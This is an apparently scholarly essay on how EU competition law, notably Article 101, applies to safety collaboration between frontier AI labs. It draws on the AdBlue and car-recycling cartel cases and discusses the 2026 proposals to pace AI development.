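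Europe may give labs more reassurance than the US about joint research without joint exploitation of the results. The US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, had not replaced them by July 2026. The EU's current guidelines, in place since 2023, state that such research rarely restricts competition. They do not mention AI safety, but they give a lab's lawyers written guidance to start from.

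It is hard to tell how much research this fear has prevented. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their cross-tests to released models because they worried about regulators. That is possible, but a company has many other reasons to keep an unreleased model from its closest competitor. OpenAI later seemed less worried. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman wrote in September 2026 that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting its safety work. Amodei did ask for a waiver, but to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which carry much more legal risk than research.

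Felstead's argument is a good reason for authorities to publish clearer guidance. It does not help show that a particular project preserves competition to innovate, because that depends on which research efforts would exist without the project.

### The three-lab collaboration of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg reprint, says he cited the airline industry as a precedent and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The other two companies did not immediately comment.

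Little else about the collaboration was public that month. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), a Greek report, noted that Lehane gave no details of what the collaboration involved. Newsbeast's *Συναγερμός για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, also Greek, described it as coordination on safety standards and catastrophic risks, without joint model development or an exchange of trade secrets. But it also said the companies had published no joint text on the scope, duration or aims of their talks, and had not announced whether they would exchange test results or adopt binding rules. Its account of what the collaboration excludes therefore deserves some caution. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* was more careful, saying only that the talks appeared to concern safety and not a broader agreement to slow development.

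These facts do not show a restriction of innovation competition. There is no sign that any of the three labs has dropped a project, or even that they have a joint research project. But Lehane's remarks do not establish that the collaboration is lawful in Europe, since the waiver he was discussing was American. Perlman reported that a senior US official wanted to hear more about such collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, which seems the right approach in Europe too.

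If the three labs only tell each other about accidents and finished findings, and each continues its own research, the number of independent efforts does not change. Lehane's airline comparison would fit this arrangement reasonably well, because an airline can learn from another's accident and still run its own flights. An agreement to slow development would raise quite different questions. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports on a lawsuit in which American subscribers accuse the labs of making such an agreement.

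If the three leading labs pooled their research on a particular safeguard, the result would depend on who else was working on it. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and xAI is a competitor outside it. If all four had comparable projects, pooling would reduce seven efforts to five, and the case would look more like Example 3. If only the leading three could do the work, pooling would reduce three efforts to one, and the case would look like Example 1, especially if each lab was a few months from using its own version.

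Which of these is realistic depends on the research. Universities and smaller companies can study deception in models whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are free to download, but they would need OpenAI's help to study the internals of an unreleased OpenAI model. The three labs should therefore be more careful about pooling work that only the owners of the most capable models can do, even though they may feel they need each other most for that work.

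Investments between the companies could make an authority more suspicious, and AI Central argues that they add to the concern about coordination. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, also invests in Anthropic, so it stands to gain when its rival does well. This might make Google somewhat less eager to maintain a competing project, though it does not turn joint research into a restriction of competition.

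According to InfoCom, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, an AI company outside the group, argued that the leading labs' calls for stricter safety could protect their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be possible in the EU if they do not stop other companies from entering the market or growing. For joint research, the European Commission sees the main danger to outsiders where a party has market power and the agreement contains exclusivity or non-compete terms. If the three labs published their findings and let Cohere use them on the same terms as they do, they would remove much of that danger, and Cohere could build a rival safeguard from the same research.

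## Necessary clauses, public aims and official encouragement

A joint project that does not reduce competition to innovate can still contain a clause that restricts one of its partners. Two labs might promise not to hire each other's researchers, or not to publish before a certain date. They could argue that the clause is necessary for the project, that it serves the public, or that a public official wanted it. The first argument works for some narrow clauses. The second has succeeded mainly in sport and the regulated professions, and the third hardly ever works.

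### Clauses the research cannot do without

If a joint project falls outside Article 101(1), so does a clause that is objectively necessary for the project and proportionate to its aims. Lawyers call such a clause an ancillary restraint. The doctrine cannot be used to remove the project itself from Article 101(1) if the project restricts competition, so the labs have to show that the project falls outside the Article before they defend its clauses.

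The European Commission takes its test of necessity from *MasterCard* (2014). Under MasterCard's rules, a shop's bank paid a fee to the cardholder's bank on each purchase, and MasterCard argued that the card system needed this fee. The Court of Justice held that a restriction is ancillary only if the main operation would be impossible without it, not merely harder to run or less profitable. The card system could have worked without the fee, so the fee was not ancillary.

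*Remia* (1985) shows how proportionality works. A Dutch company sold a sauce business and promised not to compete with the buyer for ten years. The Court accepted that a buyer needs some protection, since the seller could otherwise immediately win back its old customers. But it upheld the Commission's view that four years were enough.

Labs cannot show that a clause is necessary just by arguing that a partner would have refused to sign without it, because MasterCard's banks could have said the same about their fee. An authority would ask whether anyone could do the research on other terms. As Hua and Belfield point out, the test does not involve weighing benefits against harms, so the labs have to show that the research needs the clause, but not that the research will make AI safer.

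Confidentiality should be the easiest clause to defend. When OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their filters for each other in 2025, each could learn how to get harmful answers out of the other's models. No lab could responsibly give such access to a tester who was free to pass the methods on. The test therefore requires a duty to keep a jailbreak secret until the model's owner has had a fair chance to fix it. It does not require permanent secrecy about every finding, which would also stop customers from learning which model is safer.

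Similarly, a lab that lets a competitor test its model can reasonably forbid the competitor to train its own models on the answers, as long as the ban covers only access granted for the project. A clause that also barred the competitor from building a competing product, or from studying the model through the service open to every customer, would go well beyond what the testing requires.

When labs delay publication, the reason matters most. A paper that describes an open security hole would teach attackers how to use it, so publication may have to wait until engineers have closed the hole. Waiting until both labs have launched their next models would be convenient for the labs, but the research does not need it.

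Hua and Belfield discuss a related practice, the "heads-up", in which a lab shows competitors its research or product before release so that they can point out dangers. They warn that this gives rivals direct insight into the lab's future plans. If the labs then agree on a delay, they may be restricting competition by object. It would be safer to send the material to an independent body that reviews it against criteria fixed in advance.

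### Secondments and no-hire promises

In a secondment, a researcher from one lab works temporarily at another. The researcher will learn something about the host's plans, technology and costs, and may have to reveal something about the home lab's technology. Hua and Belfield think this exchange can be ancillary to lawful joint research. To qualify, the exchange must be directly related to the project, the project must be impossible without it, and its scope and duration must be as small as the project allows. They recommend contracts that limit the information to safety work, training in competition law, and placing the researcher in the safety team, away from sales and strategy staff.

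Even with these safeguards, they expect information to leak, because the visitor mixes with the host's employees every day. They suggest that an independent body such as the Partnership on AI could instead send in its own staff and publish regular reports on how far each lab can be trusted.

Using an outsider's staff is a sensible alternative, but the legal case for secondment is weaker if they could do the same job, because the project then does not need a competitor's employee. A secondment is easier to defend when the visitor has a skill that outsiders lack. For example, the visitor may have built the project's software and may be the only person who can adapt it to the host's models.

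A promise not to hire each other's staff is the riskiest of these clauses. In June 2025 the Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for a cartel that included such a promise. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) then ruled on a no-hire agreement between football clubs. The law firm Ashurst describes this as the court's first ruling on a standalone no-hire agreement.

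The dispute in the CJEU's *CD Tondela and Others* (2026) began in April 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the Portuguese football season. Clubs in the top two divisions announced that none of them would hire a player who ended his contract because of the pandemic. The Court compared such agreements to sharing out sources of supply, which the Treaty lists as an example of a prohibited agreement. They divide workers among employers and weaken the workers' bargaining position. The Court also noted that firms in some sectors compete above all by recruiting highly skilled people. AI research is surely one of these sectors.

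A no-hire clause can still be ancillary. According to LexisNexis, Advocate General Emiliou's opinion in the case made an exception for clauses that belong to a lawful transaction. But a safety project will rarely need one. The clause would be most likely to qualify if it covered only named researchers on secondment, ended soon after they returned to their own lab, and stopped the host from approaching them while leaving them free to apply. The labs would still have to explain why notice periods and confidentiality duties were not enough. They could not defend a general promise not to recruit from each other's safety teams, because joint research can continue when people change employers.

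### Information exchanged for the research

The European Commission applies the same test to information exchange. If a joint project falls outside Article 101(1), so does any exchange that is objectively necessary for the project and proportionate to its aims. Any further exchange needs its own assessment. The table applies this test to some likely safety projects.

| Project | Information it probably needs | Information that goes too far |
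|---|---|---|
| Testing a rival's released model | The model's version and filter settings | The launch date of the next version |
| Studying a jailbreak | The prompts that worked and whether the fix held | The names of affected customers |
| Running a shared experiment | The computing power each lab will contribute | Each lab's total capacity and what it pays for it |
| Writing a common test | The tasks, the scoring rules and known flaws | The products each lab plans to build |
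| Investigating an accident | What the system did and which protection failed | Each lab's future security budget |

The Commission's list of generally harmless information includes non-confidential technical issues, such as health and safety matters, and non-strategic scientific data that benefits consumers. Many safety findings fit these categories. But Hua and Belfield count a company's technology, research programmes and results as strategic information, and a finding about an unreleased model would often reveal all three. They consider reports on computing power particularly risky because computing is a large part of a lab's costs.

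Old information is usually less sensitive. In past cases, the Commission has treated a company's data as historical once it was more than a year old, though there is no fixed limit. Test results for an AI model may lose their commercial value sooner, since a newer model may replace it within months, but plans for a data centre can stay sensitive for years.

Averages do little to hide individual figures when only a few labs take part. If two labs see the average of their computing costs, each can double it and subtract its own figure to find the other's. With three labs, each can work out the sum of the other two labs' costs, which may still be useful. The Commission warns that even aggregated information can help companies coordinate in a very concentrated market.

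The European Commission suggests using a clean team, a small group of employees who take no part in commercial operations and are bound by strict confidentiality rules. This may be difficult in a lab where the people who study a model's dangers also help to train the next one. The alternative is a trustee, an independent third party that receives the sensitive material and passes on only what the participants need.

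If a lab mentions its next release date at a safety meeting, the law presumes that the other labs present will take account of it, even if they did not ask for it. To rebut the presumption, a lab must object clearly or report the disclosure to the authorities. If the discussion continues, its staff should leave and make sure that everyone knows why.

### From the 2011 Guidelines to the 2023 text

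Hua and Belfield, writing in 2021 when the 2011 Guidelines were in force, use the Assist Clause in OpenAI's 2018 charter as their main example of joint research. OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A lab that slowed its own work or moved staff to safety would be outside Article 101 if it truly acted alone. But if it worked with the leading project, the two would have a research agreement that might well restrict competition.

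Hua and Belfield assessed that risk using the Commission's usual factors, and thought that in an existing market a combined share above roughly 40–50% might start to raise concerns. They advised labs to cooperate as early as possible, leave enough competitors outside the agreement, and move the weaker lab's developers to related work such as safety rather than dismiss them.

The more competition an agreement between AI labs preserves, the lower its legal risk, but the less it does to slow a dangerous race. Labs that relied on the exception in Article 101(3) would have to prove that the race was making AI less safe, although competition law usually assumes that rivalry improves products.

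The 2023 Guidelines make some of this advice less reliable. Starting early protects the labs less than it did, unless the work is basic research. Moving the weaker lab's developers to safety work may not help much either if the labs agree to the move, because that lab would still be giving up a competing project.

The 2023 Guidelines mostly support what Hua and Belfield wrote about information exchange. Hua and Belfield took the ancillary test from the Commission's 2004 guidance on Article 101(3) and from earlier case law. The 2023 Guidelines state the *MasterCard* test, apply it expressly to information exchanged within a wider cooperation, and describe clean teams and trustees. A lab planning a secondment can therefore work directly from the Guidelines, although the test is no easier to pass.

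### Restrictions that serve the public interest

The Court of Justice has sometimes held that a restriction fell outside Article 101(1) because it served a legitimate public aim. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch Bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court found that this rule restricted competition, but held that the Bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and loyal to their clients. The Court extended this reasoning to sport in *Meca-Medina* (2006), where two long-distance swimmers had challenged the anti-doping rules under which they were suspended. It held that the rules served fair competition in sport and that nobody had shown them to be excessive.

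This is an exception to the usual rule that benefits count only under Article 101(3). It would suit safety research well, since the public aim need not be economic and the benefit need not go to the labs' customers, but the Court has limited it.

On 21 December 2023 the Court gave three judgments on sport. *European Superleague Company* concerned the power of FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, to approve new competitions without clear criteria. *International Skating Union* concerned severe bans for skaters who took part in unauthorised events. The Court treated both sets of rules as restrictions by object. *Royal Antwerp* concerned quotas for locally trained footballers, which the Court left to a Belgian court to assess. White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU* explains that these judgments, and one on player transfers in 2024, exclude restrictions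 by object from the exception. An agreement that is harmful enough by its nature therefore cannot rely on the exception, however good its aim.

*CD Tondela* tested how strict this rule is. According to the CJEU's press release *The no-poach of players agreement concluded by Portuguese football clubs* (2026), the clubs' agreement could be compatible with EU law. De Bandt's *CD Tondela (C-133/24)* reads the judgment as allowing even a restriction by object if it also has a pro-competitive aim linked to its particular context. That seems to go too far, because according to a CJEU summary (2026), the exception is available only if the agreement restricts competition by effect and not by object.

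The context matters earlier, when the court decides whether the agreement had an anti-competitive object. The clubs could argue that, during a pandemic, an agreement to keep teams together until the season could finish was not harmful enough to have such an object. If the Portuguese court agreed, they could then rely on the exception. AI labs could make a similar argument about an emergency, but they would need to support it with specific facts about their market, not just their good intentions.

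The CJEU's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), decided on 9 July, contains the fullest recent statement of the exception. The German football federation's rules for clubs and players also affected players' agents, who were not its members. The Court held that the exception could still apply. The rules must pursue a legitimate public aim and be suitable for achieving it. There must be no equally effective measure that restricts competition less, and the harm to competition must not be out of proportion to the aim. A court must separately examine each set of rules that has its own purpose, so a useful safety rule cannot justify an unnecessary one adopted alongside it.

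A week later the Court applied the exception to FIFA's worldwide rules for agents. Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem* describes this as confirming that the same reasoning applies to an international federation. MLex (2026) reported that the Court again left the outcome to a national court.

### Whether private labs could use the exception

This wording does not limit the exception to regulators. In *ROGON*, the CJEU refers to agreements between undertakings as well as decisions by their associations, and the German government had told it that the federation had no express authority from the legislature. Competition law also does not apply to rules that a body makes under powers from the state, in the public interest and under the state's effective control, but that is because the body is then not acting as an undertaking or an association of undertakings.

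The bodies in the decided cases still look quite unlike a group of AI labs. The German court that referred *ROGON* pointed out that the exception had applied only to professional bodies with regulatory powers and to sports organisations. A football league cannot function without common rules for its clubs, whereas AI companies can sell models without such rules. The Frontier Model Forum organises the safety work of its members, not of the whole industry. The Portuguese clubs were ordinary competitors, but they acted together with their league.

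The 2014 transport case *API* may be a better guide to how the argument would go. A body made up mainly of industry representatives had set minimum costs for Italian road hauliers, partly on road safety grounds. The Court of Justice accepted that road safety was a legitimate aim but saw no real link between minimum charges and safer roads. It found that rules on working hours and vehicle checks would do more for safety and restrict competition less. An authority could make a similar point to AI labs, since the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

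The exception would be most likely to cover a narrow rule about a specific danger. For example, the Forum's members might agree to share prompts for testing bioweapon risks only with people who had passed a security check. This would make it harder for some developers to test their models, but a weaker rule might let the prompts reach someone who wanted to misuse them. The rule would need to apply equally to members and outsiders, and ideally an independent body would do the checks.

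The exception may go no further than that for private labs. An authority would probably treat an agreement between them to hold back products as a restriction by object, and they could not then rely on the exception. Labs that only wanted to study a problem together would be unlikely to need it.

### When an official asks for cooperation

On 16 September 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that she would invite the main frontier labs to discuss how the EU could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most capable models. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) reports that she also promised to work with Canada, Britain and others on model evaluation, verification and AI security. A lab could easily take this as permission to coordinate.

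According to the European Commission, Article 101 still applies when public authorities merely encourage companies to cooperate, even if the purpose is to achieve a public policy goal through self-regulation. The article does not apply where the law requires the conduct or leaves the companies no room at all to compete, because they then have no choice of their own to make. The EU courts interpret this exception narrowly.

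Encouragement by a national authority makes no difference to whether Article 101 applies, as the General Court held in 2006 in a French case from the "mad cow" crisis. In October 2001, when beef prices had collapsed, federations of farmers and slaughterers agreed on minimum prices and a temporary halt to imports, with encouragement from the French agriculture minister. The Commission fined the federations, and the Court reduced the fines but upheld the finding of an infringement.

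A regulator's approval is not enough either if the company could still have acted differently. Germany's telecoms regulator had approved Deutsche Telekom's charges, but the Court of Justice held in 2010 that the company was liable for abusing its dominant position because it could have adjusted its retail prices. The same reasoning would apply to labs if an official approved a joint plan that they had been free to reject.

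An American waiver such as the one Amodei requested would not amount to compulsion, because it would allow labs to talk without requiring them to. The American exporters in *Wood Pulp* relied on a US law that exempted export cartels from American antitrust rules. The Court of Justice rejected their argument because the law allowed such cartels but did not require them, so the exporters could have obeyed both American and European law.

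Under its 2006 guidelines on fines, the Commission can reduce a fine where public authorities encouraged or authorised the conduct. This helps a lab little, because its agreement would still be void and customers could still sue for damages.

Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to give more certainty by formally declaring, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. It did not use this power in the regulation's first twenty years. It can also issue informal guidance letters on new questions. A speech by the Commission's president is neither a declaration nor a guidance letter, and an invitation to a discussion is far too vague for a lab to claim later that the Commission had promised not to act. Constantin notes that the Commission's only soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

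The day after von der Leyen's speech, Perlman reported that Teresa Ribera, the competition chief who saw rivalry as a way to reduce AI risk, had also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. Her position and von der Leyen's conflict less than they seem to, because Ribera could support laws that make every lab more careful and still object if the labs agreed among themselves how careful to be. But Ribera is the commissioner responsible for competition cases, which matters for any lab planning to rely on von der Leyen's support.

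European developers that are still trying to catch up have their own reason to be wary of official encouragement. They could object that a slowdown arranged by the leading American companies would protect those companies' lead, much as Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere argued about stricter safety rules. Even if Brussels supported the slowdown, a developer could complain to a national competition authority or sue in a national court, and neither would be bound by a speech by the Commission's president.

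The most secure way for the EU to get labs to do something for safety is to require it of each of them by law. The AI Act does this for serious incidents, which developers of the most capable models must report to the European Commission's AI Office. A lab that files such a report is doing its legal duty, not coordinating with anyone. But if several labs then exchange their full reports because an official has said it would be helpful, Article 101 applies to the exchange. Similarly, the Commission advises companies that share data under EU rules meant to reduce animal testing to share no more than the rules require and to use a trustee for sensitive material.

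## Where joint research becomes coordination of products

Labs that exchange safety reports can still decide separately what to build and when to sell it. Once they make those decisions together, their joint research gives them little protection. This can happen gradually, without anyone proposing a cartel, because research partners meet often and face the same technical problems. It happened to Germany's largest carmakers between 2009 and 2014. The Commission's decision against them is probably the closest precedent for the limits on AI development that several labs proposed in the autumn of 2026.

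### Research agreements that serve as a tool for a cartel

According to the European Commission, a research agreement may restrict competition by object if its main purpose is to serve as a tool for a cartel, for example one that restricts technical development. The Commission's examples include partners using the agreement to prevent or delay the market entry of products or technologies, to coordinate the characteristics of products the agreement does not cover, or to limit the improvement of a jointly developed product or technology.

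Suppose three labs jointly develop a monitor that watches AI agents for signs of sabotage. If they agreed that none of them would launch a new agent until the monitor was ready, they would be delaying market entry. If they used the project's meetings to agree how long each lab's agents may work without human approval, they would be coordinating products that the research agreement doesn't cover. If they promised not to make the monitor more sensitive than the joint version, they would be limiting improvements to a technology they developed together.

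The Commission illustrates "main purpose" with the German carmakers' case, in which most of the companies' joint work was genuine development that the Commission left alone. An authority can evidently single out one understanding between competitors in a useful project and judge it separately. The words "main purpose" may therefore offer labs only limited reassurance, even though most safety projects exist for research.

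### The exhaust-cleaning cartel

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Selective catalytic reduction removes them by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. The AdBlue is stored in a separate tank that someone has to refill. Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel* (2021) explains that EU law introduced minimum emission standards in 2007, and that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about using this technology to meet them. The decision names five manufacturers because the Volkswagen group includes Audi and Porsche.

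The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r.* (2021), the Polish version of the official summary, dates the infringement from a meeting on 25 June 2009. At that meeting, the companies agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe with a range of 10,000 km, which meant 8 to 10 litres for most manufacturers. They assumed average consumption of 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 km.

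Tank size equals consumption multiplied by range, so fixing two of these figures also fixes the third. A 10-litre tank that must last 10,000 km can supply at most 1 litre per 1,000 km. The manufacturers knew that in some real driving conditions a larger dose would clean the exhaust better than the law required, but would require a bigger tank or more frequent refills. They signalled to each other that they would not try to do better than the standards in force.

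The carmakers also exchanged information about the tanks, ranges and assumed consumption of their models, and discussed whether to launch cars that met new requirements before those requirements took effect. In 2011 they confirmed smaller tanks as a medium-term aim, but they never achieved it. The tanks they fitted stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed, and at a meeting on 1 October 2014 they accepted that they could not agree on a uniform size. The Commission treated that date as the end of the infringement.

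The plan's failure did not protect the car manufacturers from liability, because the Commission classified their conduct as a restriction by object and so did not have to show that it had made any car dirtier. According to DieselNet's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for colluding on urea-SCR technology* (2021), the Commission found that the companies had "removed the uncertainty about their future market conduct" on exhaust cleaning beyond the legal requirements. This was the first EU cartel decision based solely on a restriction of technical development.

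The decision did not concern prices or the scandal over software that cheated emissions tests. Reed Smith notes that the Commission had no indication that the manufacturers coordinated the use of such software. The Commission also dropped a similar accusation about filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence.

The fines totalled €875,189,000, about €502 million for Volkswagen and €373 million for BMW. Daimler, which had reported the contacts in December 2015, paid nothing and so avoided a fine of about €727 million, according to Reed Smith. All the companies admitted their part and settled. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before punished a cartel on this ground alone. AI labs could hardly expect the same reduction now that the precedent exists.

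CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion* reports the carmakers' argument that the talks aimed at a convenient refilling system for customers, and quotes BMW's view that the case was "uncharted territory for antitrust law". Both points have some force, but drivers could have had convenient refills without any understanding between the carmakers about how clean the exhaust would be.

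### What the carmakers were free to do together

On the day of the decision, Olivier Guersent, the head of the Commission's competition department, also wrote a letter about the rest of the cooperation. It lists eight joint activities that the department saw no reason to investigate further (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021). The letter gives the department's view rather than a formal decision, but it is unusually specific.

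| What the carmakers did together | Main reason for leaving it alone |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it separately for each car model |
| Concentrated their joint work on liquid AdBlue systems | Each remained free to develop and sell other cleaning technologies |
| Standardised the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump, and the cleaning did not seem to suffer |
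| Wrote specifications for parts | These set minimum quality, and each company could demand more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Suppliers could offer one product for all the cars |
| Discussed warnings that AdBlue was running low | Customers did not seem to choose a car for its warnings |
| Discussed a refilling network | The cars needed one, provided the companies shared demand data only as anonymous totals |
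| Prepared a common position on proposed emission laws | They could try to influence legislation, but not use the talks to coordinate on the market |

The companies discussed standard versions of two pieces of hardware, the AdBlue filler neck and the AdBlue tank. The neck had no apparent effect on how well a car cleaned its exhaust, but the tank limited how much AdBlue the car could use and therefore how clean its exhaust could be.

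Most of the other reasons concern what each company could still do alone. The dosing platform is a good model for joint safety software because each carmaker had to adapt it to its own cars. The joint choice of liquid systems is even more relevant to research, since research partners nearly always have to choose one approach over another. The joint choice was acceptable because no carmaker had promised not to pursue the alternatives.

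### An agreement to keep quiet

On 1 April 2025 the Commission fined 15 car manufacturers and their European association, ACEA, about €458 million for a cartel over the recycling of old cars. The infringement lasted from 29 May 2002 to 4 September 2017. A sixteenth company, Mercedes-Benz, had revealed the cartel and paid nothing. DW reports that Volkswagen received the largest fine, €127 million. NYU (2025) gives a total of more than €549 million, including the fines the British authority imposed the same day.

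Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million* reprints the Commission's account of two kinds of collusion. The companies agreed not to pay the firms that dismantle old cars. They also agreed not to advertise how much of a car could be recycled or reused, or how much recycled material went into new ones. They did not want buyers to consider recycling when choosing a car, because that might have pushed the companies to do more than the law required.

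In the British case, according to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*, the manufacturers set out their agreement on this silence in a document called the "ELV Charta", after the initials of end-of-life vehicles, to "avoid a competitive race". Nobody was to advertise that a car exceeded the legal minimum of 85% recyclability, even if it did. Some manufacturers complained when others broke the rule. Renault expressly asked to be left out of the part about recycled material and did not join it, so the European Commission reduced its fine.

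The CMA, the British competition authority, treated both agreements as infringements by object and made no finding about their effects. The advertising agreement accounts for about £62 million of the £77.7 million in fines, although the agreement on what to pay dismantlers looks more like a classic cartel.

The recycling case resembled the exhaust case, although it did not involve research. In both, companies could have competed to provide a public benefit but used the legal minimum as a common stopping point. The recycling agreement concerned what buyers would hear about the cars rather than what the cars could do, which was the subject of the exhaust agreement.

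### From shared findings to agreed limits

Suppose three labs study how well AI models can break into computer systems. They first publish a paper showing how models combine several small security flaws into a serious attack. Each lab then decides for itself whether to train its next model differently, add a filter or do nothing. This carries even less legal risk than the carmakers' dosing platform, because the labs have not built anything together.

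The labs then write a common set of 200 tasks so that anyone can compare models' abilities. Like the standard filler neck, a common test helps everyone and does not determine how good any product is, as long as each lab may also run other tests and tell customers its scores.

Next, the labs agree on a pass mark, under which a model that completes fewer than 20 tasks counts as low-risk. This is probably still acceptable if each lab can apply a stricter mark and decide for itself what to do with a model that fails. The carmakers' specifications for parts worked this way. But a minimum can easily become a target. If the labs tell each other at every meeting that nobody plans to do better than the pass mark, those statements are close to the signals the carmakers exchanged about the emission standards.

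The labs stop deciding independently when they promise each other not to release a model that fails a safety test. The promise prevents a lab from selling a failing model even if it believes its own filter makes the model safe, and its rivals know this. Customers may be better off without the model, but the lab no longer makes that decision alone. A very narrow release condition, such as one covering help with biological weapons, has the best chance of falling under the public-interest exception, though even that is uncertain.

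An agreed limit on capability goes further because it holds back even a lab with excellent safeguards and directly limits technical development. It would very probably be a restriction by object, as would a promise to keep training runs below a certain size so that no model could reach the capability limit.

A contract for joint tests could easily bar participants from using the results in advertising. If this stopped a lab from telling customers about a genuine safety advantage, it would look much more like the ELV Charta than a ban on misleading comparisons would. Labs might consider the broader ban harmless because it does not delay any product. They would also have a respectable reason for it, since a simple ranking based on the cross-tests of 2025, for example, would have misled customers, but a ban on misleading comparisons would solve that problem.

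Engineers could also take the last steps without noticing, as the AdBlue arithmetic shows. Suppose the labs agree that a safety monitor may add no more than 2% to the computation needed for an answer and no more than a tenth of a second to the wait. Together these limits restrict how thoroughly any of the labs can check its model's answers before users see them, even though each sounds like an ordinary engineering target. A lab should therefore consider what else a technical figure determines before agreeing to it.

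### Delays that a lab decides alone

Article 101(1) does not stop a lab from deciding alone to slow down. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, two months after OpenAI's training pause of September 2026. If each company decided alone, neither delay needs a justification under competition law, even if it disappoints customers.

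The same is true of much of what the labs promised that autumn. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reports that OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before training runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman hoped other labs would build on the practice, and they can do so without asking OpenAI. He was therefore right that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption, at least for measures of this kind.

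A lab's decision to delay a launch is no longer independent if it depends on a rival's promise. A lab that tells a rival "we are waiting six weeks" is reporting its own decision. If it instead says "we will wait if you do" and the rival accepts, even informally, the two labs have an agreement. Private advance notice of a delay can be enough to raise a competition problem, because a lab that learns in confidence that its main competitor will launch nothing before February can relax its own schedule.

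Public statements are harder to classify. The European Commission accepts that a genuinely public announcement by one company is generally not a concerted practice, but does not rule out companies using such announcements to reach an understanding. The other lab heads' quick endorsements of Amodei's proposal prove little by themselves. In its second *Wood Pulp* judgment (1993), the Court of Justice held that parallel conduct proves concertation only if nothing else plausibly explains it. An obvious alternative explanation here is that the attack on Hugging Face in July had given every lab reason to be alarmed.

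### The proposals of September and November 2026

An agreed slowdown was already under discussion before the autumn. In June, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discussed Anthropic's suggestion of a coordinated, verified pause and warned that US antitrust law might prevent it.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes three steps that raise different questions. The first is to give independent evaluators access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised to do. As Holland & Knight point out, this step does not require competitors to coordinate, but the evaluators would still have to keep one lab's plans from reaching another.

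In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Holland & Knight describe one possible agreement, under which a model that shows a certain dangerous ability would have to pass certain safety checks before its developer could train it further or release it. They add that the labs could limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. The safety checks are an agreed release condition, and the other measures limit how the companies develop their products. The third step extends coordination to authoritarian governments and depends mainly on states.

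Amodei acknowledged that some of this was legally difficult, and his request for an antitrust waiver met resistance in Washington, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Such pacing is a sensible way to avoid a race to the bottom, but a competition authority would read his description of it as rivals agreeing not to overtake each other.

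The November proposals were more definite. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit not to cross common limits until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman backed him. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and for proof of adequate safeguards before any lab passes each threshold.

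If the leading labs accepted this among themselves, they would be agreeing to limit capability, which is the kind of agreement Article 101(1) is most likely to catch. Altman and Brockman explained that labs increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards. But Article 101 protects uncertainty about what rivals will do, and the Commission fined the carmakers for removing it.

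For now, the proposal is only an invitation. Diario TI notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. It gives governments no specific role. Altman and Brockman also want AI companies to keep competing commercially, but do not explain how the companies would do that at the limit.

OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which it described as competitively sensitive. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. He also argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

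Joint work on a better measure of capability would produce a shared test and would probably be lawful. Kaplan's last objection shows why a common limit on capability would be different. If labs agreed not to go beyond a certain perplexity, they would all have a reason to improve their models in ways that perplexity does not measure. The agreement would then influence the direction of their research long before any of them reached the limit.

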